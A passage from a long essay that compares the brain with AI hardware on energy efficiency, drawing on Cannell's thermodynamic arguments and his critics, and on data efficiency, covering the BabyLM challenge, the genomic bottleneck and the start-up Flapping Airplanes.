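Heat makes particles jostle at random, so a switch needs an energy barrier to stay in position. If the barrier is *E*, the chance that noise flips the switch is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). A barrier of *kT* ln 2 gives a chance of one half, so the switch's position is effectively random. With 0.1 eV the chance is about 2 percent, and with 1 eV it is less than one in 10¹⁶. An ordinary computer dissipates all of this energy each time it erases a bit, so a reliable erasure uses about 1 eV, or fifty times the Landauer limit. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a similar figure of tens of *kT* per bit as an ambitious but realistic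 target for future chips, and 40*kT* is about 1 eV.

Synapses, however, transmit graded signals, using charged atoms called ions. When a signal consists of *N* particles that each cross at random, the number varies by about √*N*. To tell 256 strengths apart, the precision of an 8-bit number, a synapse needs about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell rounds this to 100,000 and calculates that one such multiplication takes thousands of electronvolts, or about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

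Cannell treats a nerve fibre or a metal wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must use up to 1 eV to pass on a bit reliably. The brain has about a million kilometres of fibres, which would need about 1 watt to carry an average of ten bits a second. Wiring and synapses together would need one or two watts. The brain uses ten, so Cannell concludes that it is within about an order of magnitude of the practical limit for its size.

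The assumption of 8-bit precision makes a large difference because each extra bit quadruples the number of particles a synapse needs. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, uses an estimate of 4.7 bits for a typical synapse, which would need about a hundredth as many particles as one with 8 bits. Cannell answers that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy, and that a network needs finer adjustments while learning than afterwards. That is a reasonable defence, but this part of his estimate could still be ten or a hundred times too high.

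Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain's energy use was about six orders of magnitude above the limit, raised a related objection in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. To transmit one spike, a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules and takes them back up, and thousands of ions flood through the cell membrane before the cell pumps them out. He couldn't see how this could be anywhere near maximum efficiency. Cannell replied that the synapse has to do far more than flip one bit, because it stores a connection strength, multiplies by it, amplifies the signal and updates the stored value. This explains why a synapse needs more than one particle, but it explains why it needs so many only if one also accepts the 8-bit assumption.

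### The reply

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a writer using the name DaemonicSigil responded that physics doesn't require a computer to multiply with analogue signals. It could represent two 8-bit numbers digitally, multiply them and then erase the original 16 bits. This would take no more than 16 × 0.02 eV, or 0.32 eV. Cannell's estimate for analogue multiplication works out at about 6,000 eV, nearly 20,000 times as much.

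DaemonicSigil also denied that moving information requires any minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could recover the energy used for the launch by slowing it down. Light can carry a signal without losing energy in proportion to the distance, and so can a superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance when it is cold enough.

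A reliable machine doesn't have to dissipate all the energy that holds a bit in place. It could lower the barrier between 0 and 1, gradually raise the energy of the unwanted state so that the particle moves to the other one, and restore the barrier. In principle, it could recover most of the energy this takes. Cannell quoted Mike Frank, a researcher on reversible computing, as saying that any reliable irreversible device must dissipate about 1 eV per operation. In the comments on *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, Frank explained that he had meant conventional designs, which discard the energy of the signal. He said that more complicated methods could get closer to *kT* ln 2 but generally take longer, and that most analyses leave out the energy needed to control them.

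In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes criticised Cannell's account of wiring. He argued that the voltage rises along the whole of a short metal wire at once, rather than a bit passing from segment to segment. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but less than one millivolt could send a readable signal down a wire. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so chips lose nearly a million times more energy in their wires than they have to. Engineers could avoid this by putting a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or by inventing a switch that works at a lower voltage. Byrnes thinks the physics is sound but doesn't expect anyone to manufacture billions of these devices on a chip any time soon.

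Byrnes's criticism applies more clearly to chips than to brains, because a nerve fibre has to regenerate its signal along the way. It removes Cannell's reason for thinking that future machines face the same minimum. The organiser of a prize for checking Cannell's work began as a supporter but came to consider the segment model "likely invalid", he wrote in *Brain efficiency cannell prize contest award ceremony*. He still found much of Cannell's thinking about design trade-offs sensible.

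A similar dispute concerned the brain's size. Cannell calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it lost heat only by radiation. A commenter pointed out that blood cools the brain, as liquid or air cools a chip. Shorter wires would also use less power, and heat would have less distance to travel to the surface, so by this calculation the smaller brain might be no hotter than the original. Cannell doubted that coolant could remove the heat through so much less surface area.

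### Limits for conventional computers

Cannell answered that he had always meant ordinary computers, which discard energy as they work, because those are the only kind people know how to build. Reversible computers need protection from noise, and optical parts are too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip. He agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation". His critics are therefore right that the brain is very far from the fundamental limits.

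The comparison with conventional limits is closer, but DaemonicSigil's figure of 0.32 eV isn't enough to decide it. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has several hundred logic gates, most of which discard information. If each gate uses 1 eV, the multiplication takes several hundred electronvolts, not counting the wires between gates. This is about a thousand times DaemonicSigil's minimum and well below Cannell's 6,000 eV. A conventional machine might therefore beat the brain's energy efficiency by more than Cannell allows, but nobody has shown how to beat it by a factor of a million without exotic technology.

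The restriction matters for forecasts because even a superintelligent inventor couldn't get past a thermodynamic limit, but a limit for conventional computers lasts only until somebody makes an unconventional one work. That could take decades, so Cannell's physics may be a fair guide to the first generations of AGI hardware, but it can't rule out a much more efficient machine later.

### Brains and chips, operation by operation

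Current chips are far from either limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes targets on the Landauer scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". One can still compare chips directly with brains. For a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA specifies up to 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Dividing the power by the speed gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. With 16-bit numbers, the same site runs at about a ninth of the speed, so each operation uses about nine times as much energy.

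Real programs don't reach these speeds because chips spend time waiting for data. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, assumes that AI hardware in use performs 10¹² operations per joule, including the energy used for memory, cooling and idle time. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's efficiency by multiplying its number of synapses by an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second and dividing by 20 watts.

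| Operation | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Erasing one bit reliably in a conventional computer (1 eV) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| One 8-bit analogue multiplication, Cannell's minimum | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One synaptic operation in the brain, Olin-Ammentorp's range | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| One 4-bit operation at NVIDIA's peak speed | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| One 16-bit operation at NVIDIA's peak speed | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
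| One operation in actual use, Sharma's assumption | 10⁻¹² |

At peak speed and low precision, the best chips are now roughly as energy-efficient as synapses. Of the 170 AI chips in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp used, most fell short of even the lower estimate of the brain's efficiency, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed it. In actual use, the brain is still somewhere between three and thirty times as efficient as chips.

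This gap is larger if a synapse does more than one operation's worth of work per spike. Sharma prefers an estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for the brain, which makes it 50 to 5,000 times as efficient as chips in use. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), leading chips have become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold gap would close in about seven years and a thousandfold gap in about twenty.

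A commenter on the prize results questions whether any such comparison makes sense. A computer rated at a million operations a second can take a million pairs of numbers and return a million answers each second, but a brain can't do this however many synaptic operations it performs, because nobody can give individual synapses arithmetic to do. It is also unfair to compare a brain with a computer that simulates one, as *Information Thermodynamics* does when it sets the brain's 10 to 20 watts against 400,000 for a supercomputer running a "realistic" simulation. An AI system doesn't have to reproduce the behaviour of each neuron. It is more useful to compare the energy that people and AI systems need for the same task.

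### Energy per task

People speak at about 200 words a minute. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by this rate and gets 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on recent NVIDIA chips generally used less energy per word. Some of the brain's energy goes to seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive, but Olin-Ammentorp counts all of it because the brain can't turn those functions off to save energy while speaking.

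According to Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, estimates of the energy used for a typical chatbot answer had converged on about 0.3 watt-hours. This is 1,080 joules, which a brain uses in 54 seconds, long enough for a person to say 180 words. People and machines therefore use similar amounts of energy for short pieces of writing.

Agents use much more energy. *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* quotes International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the GPUs use about 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request to an AI agent and about 50 for one that involves a lot of reasoning. Fifty watt-hours would run a brain for two and a half hours. GPUs account for only about 40 percent of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the full figure may be nearer 125 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for just over six hours.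 An agent that uses this much energy to do a person's full day of work is at least as efficient as a brain, but one that saves the person only ten minutes is far less efficient. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* adds that an agent can break one job into many calls to the model and other software, so the energy used for a single prompt is a poor guide to the energy used for the whole job.

The brain's clearest energy advantage is in learning. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in thirty years. At Sharma's efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, Kaplan's ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would use 28 gigawatt-hours, about five thousand times as much. Counting the person's whole body, which uses about 100 watts, reduces the ratio to about a thousand. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life use about as much energy as training a model with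 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) also stress how little energy a brain needs for a lifetime of learning and adapting.

### Memory beside computation

Chips do arithmetic efficiently, but they now use far more energy fetching data from memory. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much, for fetching them from memory. Cannell estimates that a GPU would need nearly 3,000 joules to read all the weights of a brain-sized network from memory a few centimetres away. If the network ran through its calculations a hundred times a second, reading the weights alone would take 300 kilowatts.

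Companies reduce the energy used per token by answering many people at once. The GPU fetches a set of weights and uses it for a whole batch of requests before fetching the next. If fetching the weights takes *k* joules and computing each token takes *m* joules, a batch of *b* requests uses *m* + *k*/*b* joules per token. With enough users, *k*/*b* becomes small, which is how language models match the brain's energy per word. A GPU serving one person uses the full *k* joules to fetch the weights for every token. Large batches also make each user wait longer.

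The brain handles one stream of experience at a time without this penalty because each synapse stores and uses its weight in the same place. It saves energy in other ways too. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) notes that only a small fraction of neurons are active at any moment, that neurons send signals only when something happens, and that packing them in three dimensions keeps their connections short. Digital chips run to a constant clock and usually carry out every multiplication, even when one of the numbers is zero.

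Memory also changes the comparison between a data centre and a brain. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site can do as much arithmetic as 1.4 million brains if each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. But its GPUs have about 12,000 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the data in the synapses of only 20 to 200 brains. Measured by memory, the site needs between 0.5 and 5 megawatts per brain.

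An AGI might not need to store that much, since current models do useful work with a small fraction of it. If it does, the shortage of memory is a much better reason to copy the brain's layout than the cost of arithmetic. Olin-Ammentorp recommends that designers of neuromorphic hardware focus on cheap, dense memory and on learning during use, because the big chipmakers are already making arithmetic cheaper. Buyers have also begun to need measures other than arithmetic speed, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced an index that also rates AI hardware on memory and communication between chips.

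### What neuromorphic hardware has achieved

Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip released in 2021, copies several of these features. Its digital neurons send spikes only when they have something to transmit, and its memory is spread among the cores that do the computing. In 2025 researchers ran a language model with 370 million parameters on it, after replacing the model's large multiplications with simpler operations. In preliminary tests the model produced text up to three times as fast as a transformer of similar size running on a small GPU, and used about half the energy. But it was thousands of times smaller than the leading models, and some of the improvement came from changing the model rather than from the chip.

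Intel's largest system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 of these chips. Intel reported more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt, about twice the peak figure for NVIDIA's 2026 site at the same precision. But Hala Point has only 128 billion synapses and uses up to 2,600 watts. At the same power per synapse, a system with 10¹⁴ synapses would need two megawatts, a hundred thousand times the brain's power. It could run perhaps twenty times as fast as a brain, so it would use about five thousand times as much energy for the same amount of activity.

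SpikingBrain, a pair of language models that Chinese researchers released in 2025, imitates the brain in software. The researchers converted an existing transformer to a form of attention that needs less computation and replaced its internal signals with counts of spikes. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, took less than a hundredth as long as an ordinary transformer to begin answering a prompt of four million tokens. Most of this speedup came from the change in attention, which has little to do with spikes. About 69 percent of the spike signals were zero, and a suitable chip could skip them. The researchers estimated that this would cut the energy for multiplication by 97 percent compared with 16-bit arithmetic, but they ran the models on ordinary GPUs and did not measure such a saving.

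The evidence supports copying particular features of the brain, such as skipping zeros and keeping memory near the arithmetic, but it doesn't yet show that a complete brain-like machine would be efficient. *Photonic‐Enabled Energy‐Efficient Transparent Neuromorphic Computing Devices* concludes that neuromorphic hardware generally still uses more energy than biological nervous systems. GPU makers have also adopted some brain-like features. Their chips use numbers nearly as coarse as synaptic strengths, and some can skip zeros.

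### Does the gap matter?

For an AGI in a data centre, electricity would be cheap compared with wages, as Byrnes says. A machine that used a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardware costs much more than electricity. At seven cents per kilowatt-hour, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site would use about $60 million of electricity a year, or $1,500 for each GPU, and such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

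Cannell accepts that the supply of GPUs is a tighter constraint than electricity, but he points out that electricity also limits how many AGIs could run. The world generates less than five terawatts of electricity, which could power fewer than 250 million AGIs if each used 20 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million. The same supply could run a thousand times as many brain-like machines if each used 20 watts.

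Power is already a practical problem for AI companies. Data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that the total will double by 2030, even though the energy needed for each AI task is falling fast. Sharma estimates that data centres used only about 0.24 percent of the world's primary energy in 2024, so the main difficulty is building power stations and grid connections quickly where companies want them. Epoch AI has argued that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. A shortage gives companies a reason to want efficient chips, but also a reason to build more power stations, which doesn't require neuroscience.

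The gap matters more for robots and phones, because they run on batteries and because each serves one person, so it can't spread the energy used to load weights across many users. Very efficient brain-like hardware could also make AGI harder to regulate. One commenter on the prize results argued that if AGI needs at least 10 kilowatts, governments have some hope of controlling who can build and run it, but that they could hardly police machines in people's basements. Another replied that 10 kilowatts is only about one rack in a data centre, which many companies could afford.

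### Hinton's case for spending more energy

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop backpropagation and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the extra energy digital computers use has an important benefit. They use enough power to make every transistor behave exactly as intended, so the same weights work on any machine that can run the program. A brain learns to use its own neurons, which are analogue, less reliable than transistors and different in each person, so its connection strengths would be useless in anyone else's head. In a 2022 paper Hinton called this "mortal computation", because what the system has learned dies with the hardware.

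Identical digital copies can also pool what they learn. A thousand copies of a model can each study different data, work out how their weights should change, and average the changes, so that every copy learns from all the data. People have to teach one another mostly through language, which conveys about ten bits a second by Olin-Ammentorp's figure. At that rate, a full set of changes for a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each (1.6 × 10¹³ bits), would take about fifty thousand years to transmit. The digital copies' advantage is still enormous even though this number exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge, since a good sentence can teach far more than its length in bits suggests.

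Copying also changes the comparison of training energy. If a model takes 28 gigawatt-hours to train and a company runs a million copies, each copy's share is 28 kilowatt-hours. A human brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in its first thirty years, and nobody can copy the result. However, a million copies of one model are less varied than a million people. Sharing also works easily only while the copies keep the same weights, so a company would lose some of the benefit if it let each copy learn from its own user.

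Hinton's argument therefore counts against copying the brain's analogue hardware, at least where electricity is plentiful, but not against copying the brain's other energy-saving features. Loihi 2 sends spikes only when needed and keeps its memory close to where it computes, yet it is digital, so engineers can copy its weights exactly from one chip to another.

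## Why people learn from less data

Data efficiency is probably the best reason to study the brain. People become fluent in a language after hearing a tiny fraction of the number of words that developers use to train a leading model. Developers can't easily make up for this difference with more data, because the supply of human text is limited and grows slowly. The brain also uses little power, but a company with enough electricity can ignore that advantage.

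### Words heard and tokens used

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies suggesting that children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. That is about 27,000 words a day, and at the same rate a thirteen-year-old would have heard 130 million. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, relied on lower estimates, from recordings that implied two to seven million words a year. That comes to between 24 and 84 million by the age of twelve, which they rounded up to 100 million.

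Most leading developers no longer disclose how much text they use, but Alibaba says in its technical report that it trained Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. English averages about 1.3 tokens per word, so a child's 100 million words are about 130 million tokens. Alibaba used roughly 280,000 times as many.

The start-up Flapping Airplanes similarly estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. A profile of the company, startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, implies a smaller gap, with people taking in "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood". Hardly anyone could reach that total, since someone who heard 200 words a minute for sixteen hours every day would take in about 1.6 billion tokens by the age of eighteen. Even three billion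 tokens would be only a twelve-thousandth of Qwen3's training text.

### What the comparison leaves out

Children also learn by seeing, touching and acting. Yann LeCun often argues that this makes up for the shortage of words. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. Qwen3's training text is about the same size, at 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes if each token is four bytes.

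The rate of one byte a second is a guess, and most of what the eye sends barely changes from one moment to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, usually with little delay, so vision can't be the main reason people need so few words.

Experiments on whether sight and sound help machines learn language have had mixed results. In 2024 researchers at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. When they gave the network a word and four pictures, it picked the right picture 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. So a machine can learn some common words from a small amount of video and speech. But *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that BabyLM used to have a separate track for models that learned from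 captioned images as well as text, and that no entry beat the organisers' own example models. This is weak evidence against learning from sight, since still pictures with captions are very unlike what a child sees.

Being able to act may matter more than the number of bytes a child receives, because it lets the child choose what to find out. Suppose the lights in a row of 1,000 are red up to some point and green after it. Someone who can choose which lights to look at can find that point in ten looks, by halving the remaining stretch each time. Someone who sees the lights in random order may have to look at most of them. A language model in pretraining is like the second person, because it doesn't choose which text it gets next.

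The comparison also leaves out how much more models learn than people do. Qwen3 covers 119 languages, along with programming, medicine and law, which is more than any person knows. Some of this knowledge can't be learned from little data by any method, because a learner has to come across each fact, such as the date of an obscure battle, at least once. The brain is proof that a learner can acquire language and common sense from little text, but not that it can acquire encyclopaedic knowledge that way.

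Finally, a trained model can learn quickly from its prompt. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred sample sentences of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But it needed an enormous amount of earlier text to become able to learn from a prompt, so it isn't as data-efficient as a person. This ability depends on circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and use what followed it to predict what comes next. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research estimating that these circuits need 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text to form. It also reports that models trained on 100 million words didn't reliably learn from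 examples in a prompt.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

If a model can learn quickly only after long preparation, the same may be true of a child. On this view, evolution did the equivalent of pretraining over hundreds of millions of years, and childhood is more like the short final stage in which developers adapt a model to its job. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with Patel, meaning that it is a practical way to give a network the sort of start that animals get from their genes. A foal, for example, can stand and walk within hours of birth.

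The usual objection is that genes can't hold that much information. Anthony Zador's 2019 paper *A Critique of Pure Learning* calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds two bits, and the genome holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Specifying which of roughly 10¹¹ neurons each one leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without the strength of each connection.

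By contrast, the genome of a small worm called *C. elegans* could hold a full list of the connections between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so the list would take around 60,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million bits.

The human genome is also small compared with a trained model. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, which take up 470 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than 600 times the size of the genome. Natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of our DNA, and most of that has to build parts of the body other than the brain. The part that separates us from chimpanzees, which never fully learn a language, is even smaller. The two genomes differ at roughly one letter in a hundred where they can be lined up, so a list of those differences would fit in a few tens of megabytes.

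This is a strong argument against taking the comparison with pretraining literally. Evolution can't have stored anything like the detail that a model takes from trillions of tokens. But babies could still be born with some abilities, and Zador argues that much animal behaviour is innate. He thinks the genome holds compressed rules for wiring, such as which types of cell connect to which neighbours. A rule like that can produce billions of connections if they follow a regular pattern. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained a small network to generate the weights of a much larger one, which could then recognise handwritten digits fairly well before any training of its own.

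The human genome's 750 megabytes are ample for storing a design, since the code that defines and trains a transformer can fit in less than one megabyte. Evolution therefore resembles the invention of learning algorithms more than a training run. This is encouraging for engineers who, like Byrnes, hope to find the brain's learning algorithm and write it down.

### What could pass through the bottleneck

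Most obviously, genes could specify the brain's architecture. In artificial networks, convolution is a small piece of design that greatly reduces the number of training images needed. A genetic plan for which brain regions connect to which could similarly reduce the amount of experience a child needs. Genes could also specify the rules for when synapses change. A learning rule takes up very little space in the genome, yet it affects everything the animal learns.

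Inborn drives could improve the data a child learns from. Newborns turn to follow a face-like pattern within hours of birth. An interest in faces and voices, which Byrnes would assign to the brain's innate steering system, keeps a child's attention on people who can teach it.

Genes also control timing. Parts of the brain change easily at some ages and less easily afterwards, and children who have cataracts removed too late never see as sharply as other people. The genome can't store a library of pictures for training the brain, but it does contain instructions for making simple ones. Before young mammals open their eyes, waves of activity sweep across the retina without any light and help to refine the connections between eye and brain.

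Nobody knows how much each of these contributes to human data efficiency. Researchers can't test this by raising a child without one of them, but they can change how they train a small language model.

### The BabyLM challenge

Teams have competed in BabyLM since 2023. The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one 10 million. Teams can use their own text or the organisers' collection, which in 2025 was 29 percent transcripts of conversations with children. Most of the rest came from children's stories, film subtitles and simplified encyclopaedia articles. Since 2025 the rules have also limited a model to about ten passes through its text. Choshen and colleagues explain that unlimited repetition favoured teams with more computers and that children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times.

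The most widely used test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent, and individual people score nearly 90. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed was GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which was trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. It scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. A network with no built-in grammar can therefore learn most of what this test covers from about as many words as a child hears.

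Small models do much worse on the constructions that linguists argue about. To turn "The boy who is hungry can eat" into a question, a speaker moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes earlier. Noam Chomsky argued that children learn rules like this from too few examples, so they must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that small models hardly beat chance on such questions, and that increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. They conclude that language models haven't refuted Chomsky, although some researchers claim they have. They don't think the models have proved him right either, since a different kind of learner might succeed without any inborn grammar.

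Methods that imitate childhood have generally disappointed. The most popular is curriculum learning, in which the model starts with easy text and moves on to harder material. Orderings devised by people have not helped consistently. Orderings based on how the model is learning have worked better, but they may have little to do with how children learn. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared text from conversations with children to Wikipedia in English, French and German, and found that it isn't reliably better for learning grammar. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reached a similarly negative conclusion about dialogue and reinforcement learning modelled on child development. In 2025 BabyLM let teams train models with feedback from a larger "teacher" model, but none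 of the resulting models beat those in the main track.

Changes to the training task or the network have done better. A winner in 2025 hid the words that the model predicted least accurately, so that more of its limited training went to them. Even so, no competitor in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT from the year before. One 2024 participant was more positive, writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that some inspiration from how people acquire language could improve learning. The organisers take a middle view in Wilcox (2025), which says that models can learn robust generalisations from about as much text as a person encounters, though not yet by psychologically plausible means.

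These results count against teaching a model the way a child is taught, but they provide little evidence about copying a child's brain, because nearly all the entries were transformers. If people need less data because of how the brain learns, then training a transformer on the stories children hear should make little difference, and that is roughly what the teams found.

By September 2026 an AI system was doing some of the best work on the problem. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system from Zhejiang University. On 8 September its model led the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track, with an average of 42.25 over nine measures, against 41.80 for the best model from another team. Qiushi Engine had added short restatements of passages to the training text. It had also hidden more of the nearby clues,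 so that the model had to use information from earlier in a passage.

The leading models were still weak at following events. In one test, a model reads a passage about objects being moved around and has to work out where they end up. The top models scored between 17 and 29 percent. The 2025 version of the test offered five answers to each question, so guessing would have scored about 20 percent.

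BabyLM models are also at a disadvantage because they get far less computation than a child's brain, even when they get as many words. In 2025 the organisers trained their 100-million-word version of GPT-BERT, which has about 120 million parameters, on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. By the usual formula, 6*ND*, that took about 10¹⁸ FLOP. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, it does about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in thirteen years, so the model used only a few millionths as much.

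### Spending computation to save data

More computation can make up for some missing data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note that the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. They ask how best to use 200 million tokens if computation were unlimited.

Training a larger network and repeating the text more often helps up to a point, after which the network memorises its examples and predicts new text less well. Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, so that a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps pushing it away from zero. The best setting was up to thirty times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily as the network grew, following *L* = 0.05/*N*^1.02 + 3.43, where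 *N* is the number of parameters in billions.

According to this formula, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several networks, each trained separately on the same text, gave a lower loss. Kim and colleagues estimate that by combining the two methods they could match the best result of the ordinary approach with 5.17 times less data. They also trained one small network to imitate eight, and it kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* trained a group of networks, with 18 billion parameters in total, on 100 million tokens. The group did as well as an ordinary model would with a billion tokens.

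Neither team needed neuroscience for this, although their methods move towards the brain's balance between size and data. A common rule for making the best use of limited computation is about twenty tokens per parameter, whereas a thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps one word for every million synapses. Developers have had little reason to train networks with so little data per parameter while new text was plentiful, so part of the gap with people exists because using more text was easier. But a tenfold saving in data closes only a small part of a 280,000-fold gap.

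Engineers have closed the gap completely in one narrow field, Atari games. The Deep Q-Network learned each game from about 38 days of play. In 2021 EfficientZero, a program from Tsinghua University, reached a similar standard after two hours, about as much practice as the people it was compared with. It did so by learning to predict what would happen next and using those predictions to plan ahead. An Atari game is far simpler than a language, but the example shows that a data requirement can fall about 500-fold in six years.

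### Flapping Airplanes

Flapping Airplanes is betting that language models can improve by as much or more. Brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded the company with Aidan Smith in late 2025, and it raised $180 million in January 2026. They treat the brain as proof that learning from less data is possible, and TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI* describes their approach as inspired by the brain but not constrained by it. They are willing to replace the loss functions that current models use, and possibly gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in nearly all deep learning. They hope the result will be useful in robotics and scientific research, where data is scarce.

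Investors in Flapping Airplanes make larger claims. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, by Cahn, calls data efficiency the bottleneck to the next stage of AI. GV's *Better Wings* predicts that the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster". Both firms own part of the company, so they have an interest in saying this. Progress since then hasn't supported their claims, because developers have kept improving the data-intensive models that these investors expect to be replaced.

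Investors valued Flapping Airplanes at $6 billion in October, four times as much as in January, though it had no product. Stanciuc reports that the company had been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and that Asher Spector thought getting 10 percent more out of each chip would be extremely valuable. He may be right, but that improvement would save computation, not data. The higher valuation is therefore not evidence that the company has found a way to learn from less data.

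The founders' goal of a thousandfold improvement in data efficiency is also more modest than their slogan that the brain is "the floor" suggests. If people really are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, a model that met the goal would still need 100 to 1,000 times as much data as a person.

AGI might not need to close the rest of the gap. By Kokotajlo's test, human data efficiency is an obstacle only if AGI requires it and researchers are unlikely to achieve it soon. Developers can teach a model language inefficiently because they only have to do it once and can then copy the model. Data for learning a specific job is harder to get in bulk. A new employee learns how a firm works from a few months of meetings and mistakes, but nobody can supply a trillion tokens about that firm to train a model. A model can read the firm's documents in its prompt, but it would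 also need to learn from years of experience there without losing what it already knows.

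## What AI has taken from neuroscience

Engineers have long looked to the brain for better learning methods. In their 2017 review, Hassabis and colleagues argue that deep learning and reinforcement learning both grew out of ideas from neuroscience or the study of animal learning. Cannell and others add that successful AI systems come to resemble the brain whether or not anyone intends it. These claims fit together less well than they seem to, because engineers have less reason to copy the brain if their systems will come to resemble it anyway.

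### Neurons and the visual cortex

McCulloch and Pitts took very little from biology. Their 1943 neuron is either on or off. It switches on when the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold, unless an inhibitory input is also active. With two excitatory inputs, it computes AND if the threshold is two and OR if the threshold is one. Networks of these units could compute logical functions, but they didn't learn. Donald Hebb proposed a learning rule in 1949, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described a network that adjusted its connections after giving a wrong answer. Later designers dropped the on-off output because backpropagation works badly with units whose output jumps between states. Most modern networks keep only a weighted sum and a simple function from the biological neuron.

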